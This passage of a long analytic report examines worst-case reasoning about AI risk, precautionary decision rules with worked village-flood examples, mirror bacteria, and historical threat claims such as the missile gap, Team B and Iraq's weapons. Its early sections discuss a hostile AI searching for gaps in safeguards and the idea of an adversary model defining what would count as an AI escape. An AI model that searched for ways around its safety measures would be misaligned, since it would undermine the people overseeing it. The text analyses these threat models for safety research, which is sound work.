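Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, noticed that people assume the worst about AI for several reasons and often confuse them. When someone objects that a scenario is far-fetched, the right answer depends on the reason for assuming the worst.

The reason closest to Yudkowsky's is that something is searching for your mistakes. Suppose ten clever people check every plan that a hostile AI proposes. Harmful plans that look harmless may be extremely rare, but the AI will be looking for one. Someone who assumes the worst for this reason can agree that such a plan is bizarre, but reply that a powerful search is selecting for plans like it. The sceptic must then argue that nothing is searching, that no such plan exists, or that such plans are too hard to find.

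The argument is different when most of the possibilities happen to be bad. Training an AI model produces one of a vast number of possible models, and some researchers think most of these have goals their developers would not want. But training does not seek out harmful models, so if half of the possible models were safe, developers would have an even chance of getting a safe one. Here the reply to "that is far-fetched" is that a bad model is likely, and the two sides should argue about the proportions. Shlegeris warns against treating a rare bad model as though training were searching for it. A hostile AI will search for the one gap in its safeguards, but the risk from training depends on how common bad models are.

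A cryptographer may assume that someone is reading every message even though she knows that most messages have no eavesdropper, because a solution that works when there is one also works when there isn't. If someone calls her assumption far-fetched, she can agree and still keep it until somebody convinces her that it makes the problem impossible to solve.

Others concentrate on bad scenarios because they think their work matters most there. Suppose the chance of avoiding disaster follows a logistic curve as safety research improves, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A little extra research raises the chance by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current chance. That is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same work raises the chance about 25 times as much when p is 50%. A researcher who thinks disaster is unlikely should therefore prepare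 for worse conditions than she expects, and one who thinks it very likely should prepare for better ones.

Shlegeris also describes a person who goes through a long list of unlikely failures and tries to prevent each one. In his example, a terrorist joins the team that labels an AI's training data and poisons the data. That will probably never happen, but if there were 100 independent dangers, each with a 1% chance, the chance that at least one occurred would be 63%. His last reason, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is that people's plans are usually too optimistic.

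Mary Phuong suggested to Shlegeris that all of this comes down to when to expect things to go badly and when to work on the cases where they do. The hostile search, the bad proportions and the record of over-optimism are reasons to believe that things will go badly, while the cryptographer's convenience and the S-shaped curve are only reasons to work on those cases. Someone who adopts a pessimistic assumption because it makes for good research has given no evidence that it is true, and should not later cite it as a forecast. Critics make the opposite mistake when they reject a design requirement because the attacker is improbable.

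In a reply to Shlegeris, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt objected that most worst-case assumptions make the problem impossible. He expected, for example, that no available technique could make a language model resist every attack while it remained good at its job. He still thought researchers should try, because they would learn interesting things. But he was more optimistic than Shlegeris that many assumptions based on observation would continue to hold all the way to AGI. Steinhardt, who wrote his doctoral thesis about worst-case assumptions, did not oppose all of them, but he thought people should choose carefully where to make them. His objection applies to the cryptographer's reason but not to the first one, because if a hostile AI really is searching for a way out, choosing a milder assumption doesn't make the problem easier.

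### How far the comparison reaches

The one-time pad is a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length, which the sender and receiver use once and then destroy. An eavesdropper who sees only the encrypted message learns nothing but its length, because for every possible message of that length there is a key that would have produced it. This is true no matter how intelligent she is or how fast her computer is. So the claim that a sufficiently intelligent attacker can get around any measure is false if it means that intelligence alone is always enough.

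The one-time pad is secure because its model limits what the eavesdropper can reach. The model does not cover stealing the key or bribing the clerk. In the 1940s Soviet officials issued some pads twice, which let American codebreakers read some of the messages. Someone who makes the circumvention claim can reply that a superintelligent AI would attack the clerk rather than the mathematics. But "sufficiently intelligent" sets no limit on what such an AI can see, reach or persuade people to do. Without limits, nobody can prove that a defence holds, and no defence even qualifies as a candidate.

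Assuming a stronger attacker makes a cryptographer's security claim easier to refute, whereas assuming a stronger AI makes a warning about it harder to refute, for the reasons Herley proved. Cryptographers' use of worst-case assumptions therefore can't make such a warning credible until the person giving it accepts a similar risk of being refuted.

Research on ordinary software gives the pessimists better support. In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) argues that we must assume any sufficiently large software system contains exploitable flaws. One example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers wrote about 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof that it would keep secrets from unauthorized users. Four years later, researchers discovered Spectre, an attack that reveals secrets through tiny differences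 in how long a processor takes. The proof was correct, but the model of the system it relied on did not include timing.

Böhme compares security tools to fishing nets and holds that some fish will slip through every net. He recommends finding a flaw, repairing both the system and the method that missed it, and starting again. This is good advice where people survive their failures. It is less reassuring for a one-shot risk, unless the earlier failures happen in weaker systems that resemble the dangerous one.

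Defenders of the circumvention claim reply to the complaint about limits that cryptographers set limits on the adversary so that they can prove theorems, but assume the worst because real people are looking for flaws. They argue that if a capable AI wants something that a safety measure prevents, it will look for flaws too, whether or not anyone has written down its limits, and that rare failures matter when the search is strong, as Yudkowsky argues.

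This answer is right about why rare flaws deserve attention, but a search can succeed only if there is something to find. Yudkowsky himself grants that if a system has no way of misbehaving, it doesn't matter how clever the enemy is. The claim about a particular measure therefore requires that the AI would be trying to get around it, that a way around exists, and that the AI could find it. Böhme's work supports the second premise for most large software systems, though not for every possible measure. The cryptographer's example supports none of the three, because she adopts her assumption without believing that such an attacker exists.

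A defender who wanted to follow her more closely could publish an adversary model for AI that lists what the system can see, which tools it has, how long it may run and what would count as an escape. The claim that a measure holds would then belong with signature schemes in Naor's third class, where checking a break may mean running the attacker. That takes some computer time for a signature scheme, but for a superintelligent AI, somebody would first have to build the attacker and then let it try to escape.

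## Acting on a threat that cannot be tested

People who can't test a threat still have to decide what to do about it. Suppose a village lies below a mountain lake held back only by a wall of loose rock. A geologist thinks the wall might give way. It never has, nobody can see inside it, and the only conclusive test would be the flood itself. The villagers could dig a channel to lower the lake, but they might be spending money to prevent a flood that would never have happened.

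The geologist's case for digging is a precautionary argument, meaning an argument for acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has established that it exists or how probable it is. It goes like this:

1. The harm would be grave and irreversible.
2. It is a realistic possibility.
3. People who wait for proof will lose the chance to prevent it.
4. The precaution is affordable.
5. So they should take it.

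Governments endorsed a version of this argument in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that "lack of full scientific certainty" was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, Hopster (2021) describes two rules that often accompany this argument. Precautions should be proportionate to the threat, and people need less evidence to act when the possible harm is greater.

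### Disputes over the premises

People disagree about which harms are severe. *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* (Carter and Peterson, 2014) gives the example of a building project that might wipe out a species of salmon in Alaska. An environmental regulator would call that a severe loss, but the construction company would not. If a severe harm justifies acting on weaker evidence, somebody has to decide whose view of severity counts. Deferring to the most worried person would lower the standard of evidence for almost everything. Averaging everyone's views doesn't work either, because the regulator has an interest in calling the loss severe and the company has an interest in denying it, whatever the real damage would be.

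This problem is smaller when the harm is more severe, since a regulator and a builder who disagree about salmon would probably agree about human extinction. *Risky Business*, a post on a London School of Economics blog, accordingly reserves the precautionary principle for total and irreversible ruin and leaves local harms to ordinary risk management.

Waiting for evidence is better than acting at once more often than people who warn of disaster tend to admit. Suppose the channel would cost £1 million and halve the chance of a flood, which would cost £1,000 million. The wall has a 1% chance of failing over the next 20 years, spread evenly, and a survey next year will show whether it is sound. Delaying the digging for a year then costs the villagers an average of £250,000, which is half of 0.05% of £1,000 million. If there is a 60% chance that the survey will clear the wall, waiting also saves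 them an average of £600,000 in digging. They should wait for the survey unless it costs more than the £350,000 difference.

They should not wait if no survey is coming, or if it would probably come after the flood. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether comparable evidence will arrive in time. Barnett and colleagues expect intermediate systems that would provide it, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the lessons that matter will come too late.

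The usual objection to the premise about cost is that people who fear the worst look at only one side. Schneier had earlier praised the habit of imagining attacks, but in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010) he criticized this use of it as "only half of the cost-benefit equation". He wrote a few weeks after ash from an Icelandic volcano had grounded flights across Europe. A plane might crash if flights continued, but grounding them meant that organs for transplant would not arrive and patients would die. A person who considers only worst cases can support either policy, depending on which disaster comes to mind first. Schneier also complained that worst-case thinkers demand proof that the disaster is impossible, and that they focus on what they can imagine instead of what they know.

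He is right about the missing half, which should be put back. His other suggestion, to place the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the status quo, is less helpful because people can describe the same choice in opposite ways. Hopster points out that cutting carbon emissions looks like a change to an industrialist, while someone else may see the emissions as a reckless experiment that ought to stop. Likewise, halting AI research would be a change, and so would building a machine more capable than any that has existed.

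### How likely the harm has to be

Let p be the chance of the harm, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of the precaution, and e the fraction by which the precaution reduces the chance. Without the precaution, the average loss is pL. With it, people pay C and still face an average loss of (1 − e)pL. The precaution is worth its cost when

C + (1 − e)pL < pL, which is the same as p > C/(eL).

For the channel, C is 1, L is 1,000 and e is 0.5, so the threshold is 1/500, or 0.2%. The villagers should dig if they think the chance of a flood is higher than that.

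They therefore don't need to know the chance exactly. Two geologists who put the chance that the wall will fail at 1% and 20% should still agree on whether to dig the channel, so a test that only settled their disagreement wouldn't help the village decide. If their estimates were 0.01% and 20%, the village would need better evidence or some way to decide without it. An untestable claim can still be good enough to act on, as long as every reasonable estimate of its probability falls on the same side of the threshold.

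The calculation goes wrong when L has no limit. As L grows, the threshold shrinks towards zero, and any imaginable threat becomes worth a precaution. Yudkowsky called this problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks you for £10 and says he will otherwise use magic powers to kill a trillion people. You think there is only one chance in a billion that he is telling the truth, but a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion deaths is 1,000 expected deaths, which seems well worth £10 to prevent. If you doubt him more, he can easily raise the number of victims.

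The philosopher Neil Manson raised a related objection in 2002. Any precaution might also cause a catastrophe, so someone who acts on bare possibilities has as much reason to fear the precaution as the threat. He compared the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The wager has the same problem, because God might punish people who choose their beliefs to avoid punishment.

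The village can include this in its calculation. Suppose that digging has a probability q of breaking the wall and causing the flood. The precaution is now worth taking only if p is greater than C/(eL) + q/e.

| Loss from a flood (£ million) | Threshold if digging is safe | Threshold if digging has a 0.1% chance of causing the flood |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 0.2002% |
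| No limit | Any chance above zero | 0.2% |

If digging is safe, a large enough possible loss justifies it regardless of the evidence. But if digging carries even a small risk of causing a flood, the chance of a flood needed to justify it never falls below 0.2%, however bad the flood would be. If the chance is only 0.1%, an unlimited loss is a reason not to dig. The decision then depends on whether the channel is more likely to prevent a flood or cause one, which we can learn only from evidence about walls and channels.

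Real precautions against large threats are usually in this position. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, asks whether slowing AI research would help to prevent human extinction or would delay "significant life improvement for millions". The delay would be less bad than extinction, but it counts toward C, which could be very large.

### Deciding without trustworthy probabilities

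Many supporters of precaution object that nobody knows the probability, p. Hopster argues that a cost-benefit analyst can either include a poorly understood catastrophe without a precise figure and get no clear answer, or leave it out and ignore what matters most. If she uses a best guess, her answer will look more precise than it is. The philosopher John Broome replies that people have to assign probabilities as well as they can while they wait for better ones.

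One alternative that needs no probabilities is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The channel only halves the chance of a flood, so the worst outcome after digging it is a flood plus the cost of the channel, or £1,001 million. That is slightly worse than a flood alone, so under maximin the villagers should leave the wall as it is. But if they could move the whole village to safety for £900 million, maximin would require them to do so, however unlikely the flood.

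The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapted maximin from John Rawls in 2006 and limited it to cases that meet four conditions:

- People lack probabilities or have good reason to distrust the ones they have.
- They care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could turn out unacceptably badly.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The villagers would care a great deal about losing £900 million for nothing, so Gardiner's rule does not require them to move. Hopster adds that people with no idea of the probabilities could not call an outcome realistic either, so Gardiner must mean that the probabilities are unclear, not missing. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that Gardiner's rule fits people's intuitions less well than a few separate precautionary practices from navigation.

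Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, considers maximin unreasonable because it gives weight only to the worst outcome. She defends a rule between maximin and the ordinary average. If an option has two possible outcomes, its value is that of the worse outcome plus a weight times the difference between the two. In an ordinary average, the weight is the probability of the better outcome. A cautious person uses a smaller weight, such as that probability raised to the power 2.5.

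In her example, people in the future may face a climate disaster worth −10,000 to them. If the present generation allows unlimited emissions, the chance of disaster is 5%, and life is worth 500 if there is no disaster. If it limits emissions, the chance falls to 1%, but life without a disaster is worth 0. For a cautious person, the value of unlimited emissions is −10,000 + 0.95^2.5 × 10,500, or about −764.

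| Policy | Chance of disaster | Ordinary average | Value to a cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited emissions | 5% | −25 | −764 |
| Limited emissions | 1% | −100 | −248 |

Someone who goes by the average outcome would allow the emissions, while a cautious person would limit them. Buchak thinks both attitudes are reasonable. The difference between them matters most when people can't repeat the gamble. Over a thousand coin tosses, nearly everyone would choose $10 for each head over a guaranteed $4 per toss, but on a single toss many would take the $4.

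Buchak argues that when we decide for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should choose as the most cautious reasonable person would. A driver whose back seat belts are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive without repairing the belts, but she doesn't need their permission to stop for repairs and arrive late. People not yet born can't give permission, so Buchak thinks we should take only the risks that no reasonable person among them could reject. One could object that they can't consent to being made poorer by our caution either. Buchak admits that she can't explain why a complaint about too much risk should count for more than a complaint about too little, but she thinks most people give it more weight.

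In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak separates two reasons for pessimism. Under ambiguity aversion, people act as if the probabilities were unfavourable because they don't know them. Under risk avoidance, they give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities. She argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for precaution.

We have another reason to agree with her when a claim is hard to test. Suppose the geologist says that the chance of a flood is between 0.001% and 10%. An ambiguity-averse villager acts as if it were 10%, and digs. If the geologist had done less work and could only say that the chance was below 30%, the villager would have had an even stronger case for digging. People who issue warnings would therefore gain by keeping them vague. A risk-avoidant villager with the weights from Buchak's example does not reward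 vagueness in this way. She would dig if the chance were above about 0.08%, instead of 0.2%, but somebody still has to persuade her that it is.

### Two proofs against precaution

Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle is incoherent, because precise versions of it contradict other sensible beliefs about choice. He criticizes, for example, the rule that we should always prefer the option with the lower chance of catastrophe, and be indifferent if the chances are equal. Suppose two policies each have a 90% chance of doing no harm. The first has a 9% chance of killing a million people and a 1% chance of killing a billion. The second has those two probabilities swapped. Each has a 10% chance of catastrophe, so under this rule we should be indifferent, even though the second is plainly worse.

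His other target is weaker. It forbids an option only if the option is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to lead to catastrophe, the two catastrophes are equally bad, and neither chance is negligible. This conflicts with the belief that a large enough benefit can sometimes justify a higher risk. A government may be making that trade when it lets a laboratory keep a deadly virus to develop a vaccine.

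Critics replied that Peterson had assumed people can compare any two outcomes and any two probabilities, whereas precaution is for cases in which they can't. Stewart shows that the contradictions arise even without that assumption. The weaker rule leads to a contradiction if there is at least one pair of options in which the much riskier one is acceptable.

These proofs defeat a rule that forbids every trade between catastrophe and benefit, unless its supporters will say that no such trade is ever acceptable. They don't affect the village's threshold, because it is such a trade. Buchak's rule also survives, because she shows that it satisfies Peterson's conditions as long as moving probability from a bad outcome to a good one always counts as an improvement.

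Stewart also describes a two-step way to combine trade-offs with caution. We first discard every option that is not the best under at least one probability we consider permissible. From those left, we then choose the one whose average result is best under the least favourable probability. Suppose the villagers accept the range from 0.001% to 10%. Doing nothing is best if the chance is below 0.2%, and digging is best above that. Moving the village is never best, so they discard it. At 10%, the least favourable probability, doing nothing costs an average of £100 million and digging costs £51 million, so they dig, whereas maximin would have had them spend £900 million on moving.

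The result still depends on the 10% at the top of the range, so someone has to defend that figure. If the villagers had no good reason to consider any chance above 0.1%, they would discard digging too.

### What makes a threat realistic

Nearly everyone who defends precaution agrees that it is required only against realistic threats. This report calls that condition the plausibility requirement, and the philosopher Henry Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement". Gardiner asks for outcomes that are "in some appropriate sense" realistic. Carter and Peterson call risks too small to deserve attention *de minimis*, a legal term for matters too trivial for a court to hear, such as the theft of one cent. American food regulators adopted the idea in the 1980s because many substances could in principle cause cancer but almost never would in the amounts people eat.

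Hopster explains how this fits with accepting weaker evidence for greater harms. People must first ask whether the threat is realistic, however large the harm. They may lower the standard of evidence because of the stakes only if the threat passes that test. Widespread illness from 5G phone masts would be an enormous harm, but no credible science supports the fear, so it fails the first test. The mugger's threat fails too, because claiming more victims adds no evidence for it.

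One objection is that any line will be arbitrary, and that a threat just above it will get a great deal of attention while one just below gets none. Hopster accepts that the line is vague but thinks there are clear cases on both sides. That is a fair answer for 5G, but it helps less with threats near the line, which are the ones people argue about.

Carter and Peterson found a deeper difficulty with accounting for doubt about the estimate itself. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a food additive causes cancer at one in a billion, but there is only a 1% chance that her analysis is right. Multiplying the two gives one in 100 billion. The additive would then look safer because we trust the analysis less, which is absurd. Hopster replies that multiplying is correct if we hold the feared outcome fixed at the worst realistic case, because weaker evidence for that outcome gives us less reason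 to take it seriously.

They are thinking about different kinds of doubt. The multiplication leaves out the 99% chance that the analyst is wrong. If the additive's risk would in that case be one in 10,000, the overall risk is about one in 10,000, and her reassuring figure hardly affects it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010. Likewise, if an alarming analysis is probably mistaken, the estimated chance of harm falls back towards what people would have believed without the analysis. Doubt should therefore make us more worried when it concerns a developer's proof of safety and less worried when it concerns a critic's proof of doom. We can't work out from either kind of doubt how likely the harm was to begin with.

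For that, Hopster suggests several things to look for:

- Do scientists understand the mechanism that would cause the harm?
- Do independent lines of evidence point to it?
- How much do experts agree, and how good is the basis for their agreement?
- Is the system one that tends to produce surprises?
- Has anything similar happened before?

The geologist could do well on most of these without testing the wall. She knows how water weakens loose rock, she can measure seepage and slope separately, and similar walls have failed in other valleys. Hopster also notes that the reason for the uncertainty should affect the choice of precaution. More research may be the best precaution if research has barely begun, but it is unlikely to help soon if the system is inherently unpredictable.

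### The court between proof and conjecture

European judges have had to apply a plausibility requirement. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union withdrew permission for farmers to add four antibiotics to animal feed. One was virginiamycin, which made animals grow faster and which only Pfizer produced. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people, and that a related group of drugs would then stop working against those infections.

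The evidence for the ban was incomplete. Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle* that the Danish laboratory whose report prompted the ban admitted there was no acute threat in Denmark, where doctors did not yet use those drugs. The EU's scientific committee found no immediate risk there and thought the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted a study of live rats as new evidence that resistance could spread from animals to people, but the committee replied that the study contained nothing new.

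Pfizer sued, and on 11 September 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance rejected all its claims, according to the UN Environment Programme's legal database. The judges held that the Council did not have to prove that the risk was real or wait for people to fall ill. But the Council could not act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". It needed a scientific assessment, as thorough as the circumstances allowed, from experts who were independent and open about their reasoning. It could overrule its committee only if it gave reasons that met at least the same scientific standard. Politicians had to decide how much risk society should accept, because scientists have no democratic mandate.

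The court looked at how the Council had reached its decision and what evidence it had, including three studies linking the feed to resistance in humans, but never said how probable a harm must be. It also gave weight to the fact that resistance is virtually irreversible once it spreads. The judges looked only for obvious errors and would not choose between rival scientific opinions, so under this approach a government with a few respectable studies would usually win.

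Pfizer's antibiotic was also an easier case than most of the threats in this report. The drug existed, scientists could give the bacteria to rats, and doctors around the world had already seen resistance to antibiotics. A case is harder when the hazard doesn't exist and nobody should create it to test the claim.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one. IFLScience's *Synthetically made mirror bacteria could pose a huge risk to multicellular life* reports an estimate of "over a decade" to do so, while Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports decades.

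In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might infect people, animals and plants and spread around the world. Asimov Press quotes their conclusion that "in the absence of compelling evidence for reassurance", nobody should create them.

The researchers had no mirror bacteria to study, so their evidence came from ordinary biology. On its own, a mirror bacterium should work exactly like its natural twin, because its chemistry would be the same in reverse. It could not digest most natural food, but some nutrients have no handedness. Mirror bacteria would grow on these at the same rates as natural ones, according to the researchers' technical report, quoted by IFLScience. In The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, the microbiologist Deepa Agashe points to bacteria that get their energy from light, which would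 need very little from other living things.

The immune system might not recognise a mirror bacterium. It identifies bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, and a reversed molecule often doesn't fit, much as a right hand doesn't fit a left glove. Drug researchers already make use of this to develop medicines, because the body breaks mirror molecules down slowly and the immune system tends to ignore them. Those qualities would be alarming in something that multiplies. The viruses and predators that keep natural bacteria in check might also fail to attack mirror bacteria. Scientists could release mirror viruses to fight them, but the technical report, as quoted by Micah Hanks of The Debrief, gives these "little realistic prospect" of preventing large and irreversible harm.

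Mirror life is a realistic threat by Hopster's tests, because it has a clear mechanism that both immunology and ecology support. There is no close precedent, though invasive species have done great damage where they had no natural enemies. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that some of the people who signed the warning had been working towards mirror life and gave it up. They are more credible because they were arguing against their own projects. The warning would probably also satisfy the Pfizer judges, because it rests on published science that other experts can check.

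The precaution would also sacrifice little. The researchers want work on mirror molecules for medicine to continue, and they see little that mirror bacteria could add. Factories might use the bacteria to make mirror drugs, but chemists can make those drugs in other ways. Suppose that we would lose 1 unit of value by giving up mirror bacteria and a million if they escaped, and that a ban would halve the chance of escape. The ban would then be worthwhile if that chance were above two in a million without it. A sceptic who wanted to build mirror bacteria anyway would have to be extremely confident that they were safe.

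An argument of the same form is harder to make for halting AI. Many companies are building AI and many people use it, so C is far larger. The biology behind the warning about mirror bacteria is mostly in textbooks, whereas critics such as Barnett and colleagues deny that any tested theory implies that superintelligence would be fatal. The circumvention claim may still be true, but the fact that nobody can safely run the decisive test in either case doesn't make it as well supported as the warning about mirror bacteria.

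The warning also differs from an unfalsifiable one because its signatories said what would change their minds. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, they write that the research should stop "unless compelling evidence emerges" that the risks are acceptable. No experiment could establish that every mirror bacterium is harmless, but scientists can test parts of the argument without building one. For example, they could expose animals or lab-grown tissue to mirror proteins and measure the immune response, since a strong response would weaken the case for a ban and little or no response would strengthen it.

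Scientists have since debated how much of the argument holds. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop in Washington in September 2025, held at the request of a non-profit that grew out of the original warning. One participant said significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking and that views varied. Others asked whether mirror bacteria could survive outside a laboratory, whether predators would eat them, and how quickly an immune system might learn to respond. Some mirror-form amino acids and sugars already occur in nature, so natural organisms may be partly prepared for mirror bacteria. The participants had no mirror bacterium with which to settle these questions, and several called for research to narrow the disagreement.

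The World Health Organization published questions and answers on mirror life on 5 February 2026. According to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026), the WHO called catastrophic harm plausible and recommended clear red lines around self-replicating mirror organisms, while leaving scientists free to study useful mirror molecules. In July, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, still described mirror life as hypothetical and wrote that it "might" evade immune systems.

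So far the precaution is voluntary. The Biologist reports that the scientists who issued the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. But one laboratory that ignored the warning could undo everyone else's restraint, which is why the immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed". RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States work with China in particular, and argues that secrecy would be impossible and destabilising.

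Scientists also have to decide where to stop. At the Washington workshop, the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that the red line might be a mirror ribosome, the mirror version of the machine cells use to build proteins, because it could lead to a system that copies itself. Joel Schneider, a chemist, thought there might still be significant technical hurdles between a mirror ribosome and a living mirror cell. If he is right, banning mirror ribosomes would give up useful research for little extra safety. But if the hurdles are low, a ban that starts at a later step may leave too little time to stop before someone makes a mirror cell.

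## Past threat claims that could not be checked, and what they cost

Nobody knows yet whether the warning about mirror bacteria is right. Seven older warnings were also hard or impossible to check at first, but we now know roughly how each turned out. Four were false or inflated, and the other three were true or very probably true, although officials doubted them for lack of evidence.

### The missile gap

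In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A month later American intelligence analysts forecast that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed. The United States expected to have 65 in 1961. Politicians began to warn of a "missile gap" that would let the Soviets destroy American bombers on the ground.

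The figure of 500 came from an earlier mistake. As the journalist Fred Kaplan explains in a chapter of Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the US Air Force had forecast 500 Soviet long-range bombers, partly because it assumed that the Soviets wanted to attack a long list of American targets and would need about that many planes. CIA economists checked the forecast against photographs of the bombers. The tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, so the factory was making planes in batches of five rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed. The agencies dropped the bomber forecast but kept the figure of 500 and applied it to missiles.

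The missile forecast was testable too, since a country has to fly a missile many times before it can rely on it, and American radar could track the flights. By August 1958 the CIA had counted six Soviet test flights. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made America's Atlas missile, had heard from Air Force contacts that the true number was much higher. He found this plausible because his company thought a missile needed at least 20 tests, and the Soviets were supposedly about to deploy 100 missiles. The CIA also thought six tests were too few for that many missiles, so it looked for more. It found none and slowly accepted that the forecast was wrong.

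Analysts then lowered the forecast, but not nearly enough, as Parkinson and Potter (2011) show in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified internal CIA history.

| Date | Launchers the Soviets had | Forecast of most agencies, early 1960 | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

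In spring 1960 an official working group reviewed about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites and could confirm only one, the known test range. American spy planes had never photographed large parts of the country, so other sites could have gone unseen. But CIA analysts had also asked American contractors what it takes to build missile bases, and calculated that 500 missiles would require up to half a million construction workers. An effort of that size should have left other signs. Parkinson and Potter write that their absence "could not be explained away".

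The Air Force explained the lack of evidence by saying that the searchers were missing it. Intelligence officers at its bomber command went further and gave briefings that supposedly proved the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

Satellite photographs settled the matter in 1961, with help from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who told the CIA and the British that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. The Air Force dissented again, and its intelligence chief put the number at about 50 in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) and expected 250 by mid-1963.

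According to Bird and Bird, the Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, although the real missile gap was in America's favour. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) says forecasts of Soviet missile strength contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and also blames people who publicly compared what the Soviets might build with what America planned to build. The search for Soviet missiles also led to the loss of a spy plane, which the Soviets shot down on 1 May 1960 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites. The flights over Soviet territory then ended.

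Khrushchev had claimed in 1959 that his factories were mass-producing the missiles, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. Khrushchev was hiding weakness, but people who worry about a secretive opponent tend to assume that he is hiding strength.

### Team B

In 1976 the CIA gave a panel of outsiders, known as Team B, twelve weeks to reassess the evidence on Soviet aims. The panel's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), says openly that the organisers picked members who took a more sombre view than the intelligence agencies did.

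One chapter concerned American missile submarines, which are safe only while nobody can find them. Since 1971 official estimates had given the Soviets little chance of finding them in the open ocean. Team B pointed out that the Soviets had spent heavily for a decade on ways to detect submarines without listening for them, such as by their magnetism or wakes, yet nobody had seen a finished system. Team B called this "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have "deployed some operational non-acoustic systems".

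The obvious alternative was that the research hadn't worked. Heavy spending was a reason to think such a system might exist, but the failure to see one was not, just as the ministry's clean audit was not a reason to suspect a spy. The panel's complaint about the official forecast was more reasonable. The forecast said the research would not succeed within ten years, which was too confident given how little anyone knew. The panel also asked for a neutral review of the evidence, much of which the Navy kept to itself.

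Team B's guess turned out to be partly right, although the argument behind it was bad. GeoGarage (2017) describes a declassified report on SOKS, a device on Soviet attack submarines for detecting the wakes of other submarines. American experts had neglected such methods because their own sonar was so good. But no public evidence shows that the Soviets ever managed to find a submarine somewhere in an ocean, which is much harder than following a wake.

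Later verdicts on the exercise differ. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* credited Team B with some valid criticisms, especially on technical points, but found that the panel on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes the scholar Raymond Garthoff, who wrote that virtually all of Team B's criticisms "proved to be wrong". His judgment seems too harsh on the criticisms about submarines, but fair on most of the others.

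Team B also strengthened the fear that the Soviets were seeking the ability to win a nuclear war by striking first. Pavel Podvig argues in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that this ability probably couldn't have brought them any real political gain, because the result of such a strike would have been too uncertain. The United States rearmed heavily after Team B's report, but it did so for many reasons, so nobody can say how much of the spending was due to Team B.

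### Iraq's hidden weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and mobile laboratories to make them, and probably held up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. The WMD Commission, led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman, later investigated these assessments. Its *Case Study* concludes that they were all wrong.

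The suspicion was reasonable. Iraq had used chemical weapons, and after the Gulf War of 1991 the agencies discovered that they had missed a large nuclear programme. They were determined not to be fooled again. The commission found that over the years the suspicion became a presumption, and analysts began to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. Some took contrary information as a sign that Iraq was still hiding them.

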